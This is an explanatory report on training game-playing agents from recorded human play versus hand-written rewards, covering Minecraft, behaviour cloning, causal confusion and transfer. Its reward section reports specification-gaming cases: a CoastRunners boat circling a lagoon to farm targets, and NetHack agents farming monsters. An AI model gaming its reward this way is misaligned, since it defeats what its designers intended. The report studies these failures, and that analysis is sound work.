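# Do game-playing agents trained on large amounts of human play still need hand-written rewards?

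## What does a reward do for a game-playing agent, and why is it hard to write?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that plays a game. It receives roughly what a human player would see, usually the screen image, and responds with moves, key presses or mouse movements. For years the usual way to train one was to let it play an enormous number of times and score the results, and somebody had to program the scoring for each game. Since 2022, researchers have also used another approach, in which the agent copies thousands of hours of recorded human play, often from many games. How far copying can replace scoring depends on what the scoring contributes to training.

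### The basic terms

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen. In current agents, the policy is a neural network. In Minecraft, where players gather materials from a landscape of blocks and make tools out of them, a policy takes in recent screen images and outputs an action such as "hold the attack button and turn slightly left".

A reward function is a rule that gives the agent a number for what happens in the game, say one point per diamond. If people program that rule for a particular game or task, it is a hand-written reward. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error: the agent plays, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards from a starting situation $s_0$:

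$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there, and $R$ is the reward function. In this formula, the designers can express what they want only through $R$.

A demonstration is a recording of someone playing that includes the screen images and the player's inputs. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict those inputs from the images, without a reward. If the players in a racing game steer left at a certain bend, the cloned policy learns to steer left when that bend appears. Pre-training is a large first stage of training on broad data, such as videos of thousands of people playing Minecraft. Fine-tuning continues the training on something narrower, such as recordings of people building houses or a reward for diamonds.

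### Three jobs

A reward does three jobs that are easy to confuse. This report separates them to organize the evidence, though textbooks do not usually divide them this way.

- Stating what counts as success. In chess a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that settles what the agent should achieve.
- Guiding the search for success. An agent that starts out pressing buttons at random needs some sign that it is getting warmer.
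- Correcting the agent in situations that the recordings do not cover.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), a paper on an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, asks what goal the agent should pursue and how to measure its progress. These questions are close to stating the goal and guiding the agent. Correction becomes a separate problem only when the agent learns from demonstrations, because an agent trained purely by trial and error always learns from situations that its own actions led to.

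The clearest illustration of the correction problem comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). They cloned a human driver in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps of expert driving did not make the kart fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., they cloned a planning program that had full access to the game's internals. The program always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck when it was pressed up against one.

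Ross and Bagnell considered a cloned policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the demonstrator visits. They showed that over $T$ steps its expected cost can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, because one error can lead to unfamiliar situations where further errors are more likely. For example, an agent that takes 20 actions a second takes 1,200 in a minute. If it errs once in 10,000 actions, it would average 0.12 errors in that minute if errors stayed isolated, but 144 in the worst case. The effect may be far smaller in real games. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same drift into states the expert rarely or never visited, and calls it covariate shift.

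A reward can fill this gap because it can score any action in any state the agent reaches. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for adding RL to a game agent that had already learned from recordings, since going beyond the demonstrations takes feedback on the states that the agent's own actions reach. That feedback doesn't have to be a reward. Ross and colleagues let the cloned driver drive, collected the expert's steering for the situations it got into, and retrained on everything gathered so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. But this method needs an expert on call, which a fixed library of recordings can't provide.

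### Searching for a log

The usual first step in Minecraft is to get wood from a tree. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the work that brought large-scale pre-training on human play to the game, had their agents use the same mouse and keyboard controls as people, at 20 actions a second. With those controls, a player already facing a tree must attack for 60 consecutive actions, or three seconds, to gather a single log. People hold down a button and think nothing of it. For a policy that attacks at random half the time, the chance of success is

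$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} = \frac{1}{2^{60}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}150{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

If such an agent stood in front of a tree and pressed buttons at random, it would need about 3.7 billion years of play, on average, to get its first log. The reinforcement learning experiments in the same paper ran for about 16.8 billion frames, or roughly 27 years of play.

"One point per log" correctly defines success here, and a program can check it. But trial and error can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, and the agent essentially never collects a log to begin with. When Baker and colleagues ran RL from a randomly initialised policy and included logs in the reward, the agent never learned to collect them reliably, though it occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves.

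The result of this calculation depends heavily on the starting policy. If the agent attacks 90% of the time when it faces a tree, it succeeds about once in 560 tries, which gives RL some successes to learn from. So copying people may be useful even if it doesn't produce a finished player, because it can make success common enough for trial and error to find.

Researchers have also changed the game to make logs easier to break. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an agent called Dreamer learned to collect diamonds from scratch, with no human data. Dreamer used an easier block-breaking setting from earlier work, which the paper justifies on the grounds that a policy acting partly at random would struggle to keep a key pressed for long. Results from different Minecraft agents are therefore hard to compare, since some agents never needed the 60 presses to break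 a log.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A reward is sparse if it is zero in almost every situation, like the one for logs. Many games have sparse rewards if the agent is scored only on what ultimately matters. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the typical case, in which only the end of the game carries a reward of −1, 0 or +1, and the learning method has to work out which earlier moves deserve credit. This is hard in a long game, even if the agent sometimes wins.

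The standard remedy is a shaped reward, which adds rewards for intermediate steps. Baker and colleagues wrote one for making a diamond pickaxe. They worked backwards from the pickaxe through everything a player needs to make it and listed 15 items, with rewards ranging from an eighth of a point per log (for up to eight logs) to eight points for the pickaxe itself. They still call this reward sparse, because human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making the iron pickaxe that can mine it.

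They also call the reward function "deceptive" in places, although each reward on the list is sensible on its own. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the points for cobblestone is to dig straight down. That leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs a crafting table to make the next item, the stone pickaxe.

One could go finer still and pay for each blow against a tree, but then an agent might do nicely by hitting trees forever and never felling one. Murphy gives the equivalent in football: an agent that earns points for touching the ball may learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. There is a mathematical safeguard against this. If each extra payment has the form

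$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

then the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the action, $\Phi$ is a function that rates how promising a situation is, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ it is easy to see why. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ pays $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, moving back pays $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s')$, and the round trip earns nothing. The difficulty moves into $\Phi$, because somebody now has to rate the situations of an open-ended game like Minecraft, and a poor rating, though it cannot change which policy is best, may do little to help the agent find it.

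In practice, people often use whatever number is already available as the reward. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, notes that a program can easily detect this achievement, but that it is too rare to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over instead of working toward the amulet.

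### The boat that did not race

Sometimes the problem is how the reward defines success. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by RL on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly award points for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect racing well and used it as the reward.

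The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. But its score, the only measure used in its training, was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

There are two ways to describe the mistake, and they suggest different repairs. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which was meant to guide the boat towards finishing the race but made going in circles the best policy. The repair is then a better guide along the course. OpenAI treats the score as a bad proxy for what the designers wanted, and the repair is to reward finishing. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had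 been no lagoon. The flaw depended on the map, so reading the reward function alone would not have revealed it.

CoastRunners has a finish line that a program can check, but other goals are hard to program at all. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on a Minecraft task in which it must make a "beautiful" waterfall and take a picture of it from a good spot. A program can check whether there is water, but there is no obvious formula for whether the waterfall is beautiful or the spot is good.

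### Games that do not report what happened

Even when designers know exactly what they want, and it is as simple as "gather wood", they still need a program that can detect when it has happened. This is easy in a research environment, where the program can read the game's internal state and check the player's inventory. Commercial games rarely allow this. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the first paper on DeepMind's SIMA agents, notes that developers did not design commercial games to report whether a player has completed an arbitrary task.

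*SIMA 2* instead used programs to score some tasks. These programs read text on the screen, such as a pop-up announcing a new item, or checked pixel colours and the agent's own key presses. Some checks required the text to stay up for several seconds, to favour behaviour that looked intentional. Such programs can detect only outcomes that leave a recognisable trace on the screen or in the inputs. For the other tasks, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded. That works for a test, but RL can require judging millions of attempts.

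Even a visible score does not always provide a usable reward. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) screened 2,522 small browser games for training and kept 395. Each game had to be self-contained and have an identifiable score that changed often, so the rejections do not reflect missing scores alone. Still, about five in six games failed, even though they were small. For commercial games, Ouyang and colleagues call programmed rewards "difficult to scale". Someone has to write separate checks for each new game.

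### The hope in recorded play

Recordings of people playing games seem to contain much of what is hard to program. A player who gathers a log on video holds the button for the full three seconds, so an agent that copies the video doesn't have to search for that action. The player then usually makes planks and tools, and that sequence gives some evidence of what players are trying to do. OpenAI's 2016 post on the boat race suggested learning from demonstrations to avoid specifying a reward directly, since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course and an agent that imitated them would too.

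By October 2026, Ryu and colleagues had built an agent that got as far as an iron pickaxe in Minecraft with no reward and no record of which keys human players had pressed. They trained a video model on about 2,900 hours of human play, fine-tuned it further, and used it to generate short videos of what should happen next. The agent learned by trial and error which keys would make the game match those videos.

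## How can an agent learn to play from recordings without any reward?

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only to predict what a player pressed next, so the training doesn't depend on whether that key press turned out well.

### The cloning objective

Baker and colleagues trained their Minecraft policy by minimising this sum over their recordings:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

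Here $o_t$ is the screen image at step $t$, $a_t$ is the player's action at that step, and $T$ is the number of steps in the recording. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a network whose adjustable numbers are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$ is the probability it assigns to the player's actual action, based on the images up to that step. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the total penalty.

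A policy that did this perfectly would choose each action as often as people did, rather than always choosing the best one. If 70% of the recorded players turn left at a fork, the policy with the lowest penalty turns left 70% of the time, even if the treasure is on the right. The sum also counts every player's actions equally, so the policy learns as much from a beginner who walks into lava as from an expert who walks around it.

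The policy also has to predict whole combinations of keys. Suppose half the players in some situation move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that decided on each key separately would press each of the four keys 50% of the time, so it would sometimes move forward and drop an item, which no player did. Baker and colleagues therefore had the policy choose among 8,461 combinations and, whenever the mouse moves, choose separately among 121 mouse movements.

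### Labelling videos with the missing key presses

The formula requires the player's action, $a_t$, but online videos show only the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer what the players had pressed.

They began by paying contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft in a program that recorded both the screen and the inputs. At first the contractors had no particular task and simply played as they normally would. On 1,962 hours of these recordings, Baker and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the images before and after it:

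$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t, \ldots, o_T)$$

The inverse dynamics model sees images up to $o_T$, while the policy sees them only up to $o_t$. It received 128 images at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play. If the inventory is closed in one image and open in the next, the player pressed the inventory key. A policy has to predict that key press before the inventory opens, which means guessing what the player wants to do. Inferring the action afterwards is much easier, and the inverse dynamics model needed only about a hundredth as much data as a policy cloned from the same recordings. On contractor recordings not used in its training, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

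Baker and colleagues then ran the inverse dynamics model over about 70,000 hours of online video. They treated its guesses as the players' actions and trained a policy on them by behaviour cloning. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors. Paying contractors at the same wage to record that much play would have cost $1.4 million. In a later test on a smaller set of videos, an inverse dynamics model trained on 100 hours of contractor play (about $2,000) produced labels roughly as useful as those from the full model.

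The same recipe works outside Minecraft. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) applied it to simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS games. They trained one policy on a tenth of their labelled recordings and another on the same tenth plus public videos labelled by an inverse dynamics model. The extra videos lowered the perplexity on held-out recordings from 1.40 to 1.08. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty from the cloning formula, so the typical probability assigned to the correct action rose from about 71% to about 93%. The full agent played most of the games it had trained on at about the level of a novice.

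### What the cloned Minecraft policy could do

Baker and colleagues first tested their policy zero-shot, meaning without further training for a task. Across 2,500 one-hour games, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, or about one every five hours. Their human contractors averaged 5.44 per hour, or about one every 11 minutes.

The cloned policy made crafting tables, which take a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions, with no reward for logs, planks or tables. It also swam, hunted animals, ate what it found, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But it never went on from crafting tables to making tools.

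More video helped when Baker and colleagues trained policies on amounts ranging from one hour of play to the full 70,000. Only policies trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. However, the policies differed in more than the amount of data. Those trained on up to 1,000 hours copied contractors, with true key presses, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more copied labelled web videos. The policy trained on all 70,000 hours also had a network about seven times larger than the rest.

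In a separate comparison of zero-shot play, a network with 71 million parameters played better than the one with 500 million. After both were fine-tuned on recordings from the contractors' version of the game, the larger one played better. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had fitted the visual quirks of web videos too closely, and that a little fine-tuning was enough to correct this.

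They fine-tuned the policy on two narrower sets of recordings, still by behaviour cloning. One set contained the first five minutes of web videos in which players seemed to be starting a new world. The other contained recordings of contractors who had 10 minutes to build a basic house. The gains are relative to the zero-shot policy, which had no fine-tuning.

| | Early-game videos | House-building recordings |
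|---|---|---|
| Amount of play | about 3,000 hours | about 420 hours |
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| New abilities | none | wooden and stone tools |

If the factor of 213 applies to the rate of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, the fine-tuned policy made about 40 an hour, over seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. A player can reuse a crafting table and rarely needs 40, so the new tools are better evidence of progress. Making them takes more steps, because the player has to place the table, open it, make a wooden pickaxe and use that to mine stone.

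The large set of web videos mattered for these results too. When Baker and colleagues fine-tuned policies pre-trained on different amounts of data, only the one pre-trained on all 70,000 hours learned to make stone tools. Zero-shot play stopped improving a third of the way through pre-training, but the fine-tuned policies kept improving with longer pre-training. The policy had apparently learned skills from the videos that it seldom used until fine-tuning on narrower recordings made them more likely.

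### Small errors can grow

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound on the loss from a cloned policy's errors, described earlier, comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step, the chance of at least one error in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. If a single error can spoil every step of the game, it can cause a loss of up to $T$. Multiplying these two worst cases gives $T^2\epsilon$.

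In a game of 100 steps with an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound allows an average of 10 extra bad steps per game. If the agent cannot recover from an error, like a kart that has gone over the edge of the track, it loses an average of about 4.9 steps per game, because the first error usually comes partway through. In a game of 200 steps, it loses 18.8, nearly four times as many. If the agent could correct every error immediately, it would lose 0.1 steps in the shorter game and 0.2 in the longer one.

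The harm an error does therefore depends on the game. Ross and colleagues express this with a number $u$, the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. If the policy errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, it does at most $uT\epsilon$ worse than the expert over a game of $T$ steps. When $u$ is small, this bound grows only in proportion to the length of the game. In Minecraft, a wrong turn in a forest wastes a few seconds, while a fall into lava can destroy everything the player is carrying.

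For over a decade, researchers commonly took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods with an expert on call. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from fixed recordings does not have to scale so badly. They considered a policy trained with the negative-logarithm penalty above and proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

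$J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's expected total reward, and $J(\hat\pi)$ is the clone's. $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a game, $n$ is the number of recorded games, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The reward here only measures the result, and the clone never receives it.

The length of the game does not appear in the formula. If a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, then $R = 1$, and a longer game requires no more recordings than a short one. If it gives a reward of up to 1 at every step, then $R = T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$.

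The improvement comes from treating each game as a whole. Ross and Bagnell bound the chance of an error anywhere in the game by multiplying the error rate per step by $T$, whereas Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. The demonstrator and the clone play identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is playing. A policy that predicts entire recordings well keeps this chance low, and one disagreement reduces the total reward by at most $R$. In tests on the Atari game BeamRider and a simulated walking robot, clones of RL-trained experts fell no further behind as the episodes got longer, which is consistent with the theory.

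But some of the theorem's conditions fit human play poorly. The theorem requires the network to use the same parameters at every step, which nearly all cloned policies do in practice. It also requires the demonstrator to always do the same thing in the same situation, but two people facing the same tree may well act differently. Foster and colleagues showed that for demonstrators who vary, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the game's length if there are rewards at every step. Finally, the theorem assumes that one of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly. Players act on plans the screen never shows, so a network that sees only the screen may be unable to match them.

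Where the result applies, a clone trained on enough recordings will rarely make a first mistake, but the result doesn't show that the clone could recover from one. Extra recordings don't always make first mistakes rare, either. The kart kept falling off its track even after training on more and more laps of expert driving.

### Learning to repeat the last key press

Cloning can also fail even when the network predicts the recorded actions well during training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But it can't use the light to decide when to brake on the road, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes. If the dashboard is hidden,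 the network has to rely on the view through the windscreen and drives better. De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, though researchers now usually call it causal confusion.

In games, the player's previous action often works like the brake light. de Haan and colleagues drew the last action as a small number in the corner of the screen in Atari games. In Pong, the policies that could see the number predicted held-out recordings better than those that couldn't, but scored fewer points. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the recordings better than one that didn't. But it drove 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other policy, and crashed about twice as often, although the number of crashes varied widely.

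*Game-TARS* (2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed team about an agent trained on more than 20,000 hours of play, shows why imitation can so easily teach an agent to repeat its last action. Over 90% of the actions in its recordings were the same as the one before, though the share differed between games. At 10 or 20 actions per second, a player who holds down the forward key for one second produces 10 or 20 identical examples. A policy that always repeated its last action would get all of these repeats right, but it would never start or stop anything.

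The ByteDance team's remedy is to count repeated actions less. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k_t-1}\,\log P(a_t \mid H_t)$$

where $H_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done before choosing action $a_t$, and $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row, including this one, on which the player did the same thing. The team set $\gamma$ to 1/2. Suppose a player holds the forward key for five steps and then jumps:

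| Step | Action | $k_t$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | forward | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | forward | 3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | forward | 4 | 1/8 |
| 5 | forward | 5 | 1/16 |
| 6 | jump | 1 | 1 |

The five forward steps now have a combined weight of about 1.94 instead of 5, which raises the jump's share of the total from 17% to 34%. The run's weight never exceeds 2, however long the player holds the key, so the jump always counts for at least a third of a sequence like this one.

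With this change, the agent's overall accuracy at predicting recorded actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on the steps where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%. The agent also played better, so overall prediction accuracy was a misleading way to compare the two versions. Its success rate rose from 14.5% to 22.2% on Minecraft combat tasks and from 37.8% to 42.3% on tasks that involve menus. On tasks such as exploring and collecting, the difference was small (44.9% to 46.2%).

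Other teams have used blunter fixes. Baker and colleagues found that people press nothing on 35% of steps, while the team's early cloned policies often did nothing on 95%, so they deleted the steps with no input from the recordings. *Game-TARS* objects to this because waiting is sometimes the right thing to do. Yue and colleagues found that their agent had good prediction scores but played badly until they hid its past actions from it. Hiding them had a drawback. During the countdown in Need for Speed, a player can put the car into gear at any point, and a policy that can't see whether it has already done so can't learn how shifting into gear becomes more likely as the countdown runs.

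A small timing error in the recordings can cause the same kind of confusion. In the ByteDance team's data, delays in the recording software paired some inputs with slightly later images that already showed the effect of the key press. A policy trained on such data learns to infer actions from their effects, as an inverse dynamics model does, but in live play it must act before the effect appears. The team corrected the timing by matching the cursor's path on the screen to the recorded mouse movements.

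All of these fixes require someone to already know which cue is misleading. The same is true of *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), which named the habit of repeating the last action the "copycat problem" and tackled it using recordings alone. De Haan and colleagues wanted a method that could find the misleading cue by itself. They trained one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, then looked for the subset of inputs that captures the real causes of the expert's actions. In general, recordings alone can't show which cues are causes, so they either asked an expert what to do in selected situations or let the network play and measured its reward. The second option uses reward to correct the agent, even though the agent learned its actions by copying.

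These problems still had no general fix in November 2026, when the robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* described them as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

### Better prediction, worse play

Prediction error on held-out data, the usual check on a trained network, is a poor guide to how well a cloned policy plays. Baker and colleagues noticed that their policy's loss on contractor recordings began to rise early in training, although its play did not get worse.

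Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied such oddities with simulated robot arms. They wrote programs that move the arms in a human-like way, with varied routes and occasional mistakes, so they could generate as many demonstrations as they liked. The trained policies' success rate often kept rising long after their predictions on held-out demonstrations had started to get worse. In two tasks, policies trained on the larger of two sets of demonstrations did slightly worse than those trained on the smaller one, though both sets came from the same program. Park and Levine don't have a firm explanation, but they suggest that a policy that has nearly memorised its demonstrations may stay closer to them and so run into fewer unfamiliar situations.

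They also found that a policy can do better by looking less often. A policy that chose one action at a time almost completely failed at two tasks, even with a constant supply of new demonstrations. A policy that committed to 25 actions at once, or half a second of movement, succeeded far more often. Making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound, but this can't fully explain the difference, because a policy that still chose every action separately, based on what it had seen a randomly chosen fraction of a second earlier, also did well. Part of the trouble seems to be that people follow through on plans, and a policy that sees only the current moment can't tell which plan it is in the middle of.

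Showing the policy the last half second, which should fix that problem, improved its predictions but could make the robot worse at the task. Park and Levine consider causal confusion a possible cause, but also note that a policy with more inputs has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. In another test, they multiplied some inputs by 10 or 0.1, which left the information unchanged. Prediction scores were almost identical, but success rates differed widely. The policy's error in the situations it reached while acting on its own tracked success better than the prediction scores did.

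These were robot tasks with scripted demonstrators, so the effect sizes may not carry over to games. But the history result agrees with the driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V and with what Yue and colleagues saw in their games. Cloning also does not remove the need to define success. Park and Levine could identify the better policies because their simulated tasks have a test for success. Yue and colleagues found it time-consuming to build automatic scoring for even one game, so they mostly judged their agent by watching it play.

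### Choosing what to copy

A cloned policy imitates whatever is in its recordings, so choosing the recordings is a way of choosing its goals. Baker and colleagues wanted a policy for Minecraft's survival mode, in which players start with nothing and must gather or make everything they use. They searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained words such as "multiplayer", "timelapse" or "skyblock". That left about 270,000 hours of video.

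Baker and colleagues then paid workers to sort 8,800 video images into clean survival play, survival play with logos or other overlays, and everything else. The workers could recognise survival mode by the health and hunger bars at the bottom of the screen. A classifier trained on their answers cut the collection down to the 70,000 hours that the policy copied. Baker and colleagues filtered the videos partly to save computing power, and thought that a large enough network might have coped with the unfiltered collection. But the filter also determined what sort of player the policy would imitate. It kept people who start with nothing and therefore gather wood, so the policy had examples of wood gathering to copy even though nobody wrote a reward for it.

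Fine-tuning narrowed the choice further. For the house-building recordings, Baker and colleagues told contractors to build a basic house from simple materials, using wooden or stone tools. Many contractors spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then mining stone for better tools. The policy fine-tuned on their play learned to make those tools too. To get the same result with reinforcement learning, a programmer would have had to decide how many points a wooden pickaxe is worth. Here the contractors worked out the intermediate steps themselves from one sentence of instructions, for about $8,000.

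Later teams have used other models for some of this sorting. Yue and colleagues used a commercial vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge from titles, descriptions and thumbnails whether videos were relevant, and then cut out scenes that weren't gameplay.

Filters like these select a kind of play but do little to separate good play from bad. A health bar on the screen shows that the player is in survival mode, but it looks the same whether they are about to find diamonds or dig into lava.

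## Do skills learned from many games carry over to new ones?

A cloned policy needs recordings of the game it is going to play. If its skills carried over to other games, people could skip both the recordings and the reward for each new game. Tests of this vary widely in difficulty. The easiest gives the agent a new task in a game it trained on, such as fighting an unfamiliar monster in Minecraft. A harder test uses a held-out game, which researchers kept out of the training data, but lets the agent fine-tune on some recordings of it first. In a zero-shot test, the agent plays a held-out game without any practice.

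### New tasks in a familiar game

In *Game-TARS*, the ByteDance team tested its agent on more than 800 Minecraft tasks, each with a written instruction and a starting world that the agent had not seen. Minecraft itself was in the training data. The agent succeeded at 72% of tasks that involved exploring and handling objects, 66% of combat tasks and 55% of tasks that involved menus. The best results from earlier agents were 42%, 32% and 37%.

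Adding about 200 billion tokens of recordings from other games (a token is a small piece of text, image or action) raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding captioned images, questions about pictures and videos, and records of agents doing other computer work raised it to 72%. The agent also trained on far more data in total, so the improvement doesn't show that training on other games helps as much as training on the same amount of Minecraft data would.

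Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained an agent called Open-P2P on more than 8,300 hours of play from over 40 games. It succeeds the agent from *Pixels to Play*, which Yue and colleagues hoped would eventually play unseen games at a non-trivial level, though they tested it only on games it had trained on. They also tested Open-P2P only on games from its training data: Doom, Quake, two Roblox games and two simple games that the team built for measurement.

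Within those games, size helped. In the simple shooting game, the largest network hit its opponents 37 more times than they hit it, compared with 24 for the smallest. The team's own members judged videos of the agents without knowing which network was playing, and they preferred the largest. Prediction also improved with more data, along the curve

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

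where $L$ is the perplexity of the key presses on held-out recordings and $D$ is the number of screen images in the training data. At 500 million images, about 7,000 hours, the formula gives 1.129. Unlimited data would bring it down only to 1.111, so the largest network had little left to gain from more recordings of this kind. But the held-out recordings come from the same games as the training data, so the curve can't say how the agent would do in a different one.

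More varied video did not clearly help either. Yue and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model to label a collection of online videos about ten times as large as their own recordings, then pre-trained a mid-sized network on it. This lowered the prediction error substantially, but the judges did not significantly prefer the resulting play. The researchers suspect that the unrelated videos taught the network movements that look out of place in any particular game.

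More data did help with the tendency to repeat the last key press. Unlike the 2025 agent, Open-P2P receives its past actions as input, which the team found makes its play more human-like. To check what the network was relying on, they replaced some screen images with images from other scenes of the same game, kept the recorded key presses the same, and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions generally changed more with bigger networks and bigger datasets, which means those networks relied more on the screen. Relying on the screen is probably necessary for playing a new game, but it is far from sufficient.

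### Copying players from a thousand games

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. To get the key presses, which video files don't include, they used videos in which players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the buttons lighting up as they press them. Their software located the gamepad by comparing 25 images from each video with about 300 templates, and a network then identified the button presses and joystick positions. On recordings with known inputs, the network identified the buttons correctly 96% of the time and accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick positions.

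They then covered the gamepad in the training images. Otherwise, the policy could have read the player's inputs off the screen instead of learning to choose them from the game. They also removed stretches of video in which the player was pressing something less than half the time, which cut the collection from 71,000 hours to 40,000.

The thousand games in the collection are an uneven sample of all games. Fifteen of them have more than 1,000 hours each, so together they make up at least three-eighths of the total hours. Action role-playing games account for 35% of the hours and platformers for 18%. Games played with a keyboard, including most strategy games, are scarce.

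The policy can only react quickly to what is on screen. It takes in one image and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions, and it can't follow instructions or plan over long periods. Magne and colleagues tested it on 30 tasks in 10 commercial games, with people judging whether it succeeded. Eleven tasks were fights, 10 involved getting somewhere, and nine depended on a mechanic specific to the game.

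Magne and colleagues' policy completed some tasks in games of several genres without any fine-tuning. They had not held these games out of training, and they note that the policy may have seen some of the fixed levels. It did about as well in games that generate a new level each time, so it wasn't just replaying memorised routes, but a new level of a familiar game is much easier than a new game.

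### What 30 hours of practice are worth

To test transfer, Magne and colleagues removed one game from the collection, pre-trained a policy on the rest, and fine-tuned it on recordings of the removed game. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on those recordings alone, with the same amount of computing. They did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike (a dungeon game with randomly generated levels) seen from above at an angle.

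Pre-training improved task completion by an average of 25% in the role-playing game and 10% in the roguelike. With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to the game. All of these are relative gains:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{p_{\text{pre-trained}} - p_{\text{scratch}}}{p_{\text{scratch}}}$$

A 52% relative gain in $p$, the share of attempts that succeed, could mean a rise from 50% to 76% or from 5% to 7.6%. The first agent would be a useful player, but the second would still fail more than 90% of the time, so we can't tell from the relative gain whether the agent can play the game.

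The comparison does show a form of transfer: a policy already trained to imitate play in other games learns more from the same recordings of a new game than a policy without that training. The three numbers fall in roughly the order one would expect, since dodging and striking work similarly in many role-playing games, while a mechanic that exists in only one game has to be learned there.

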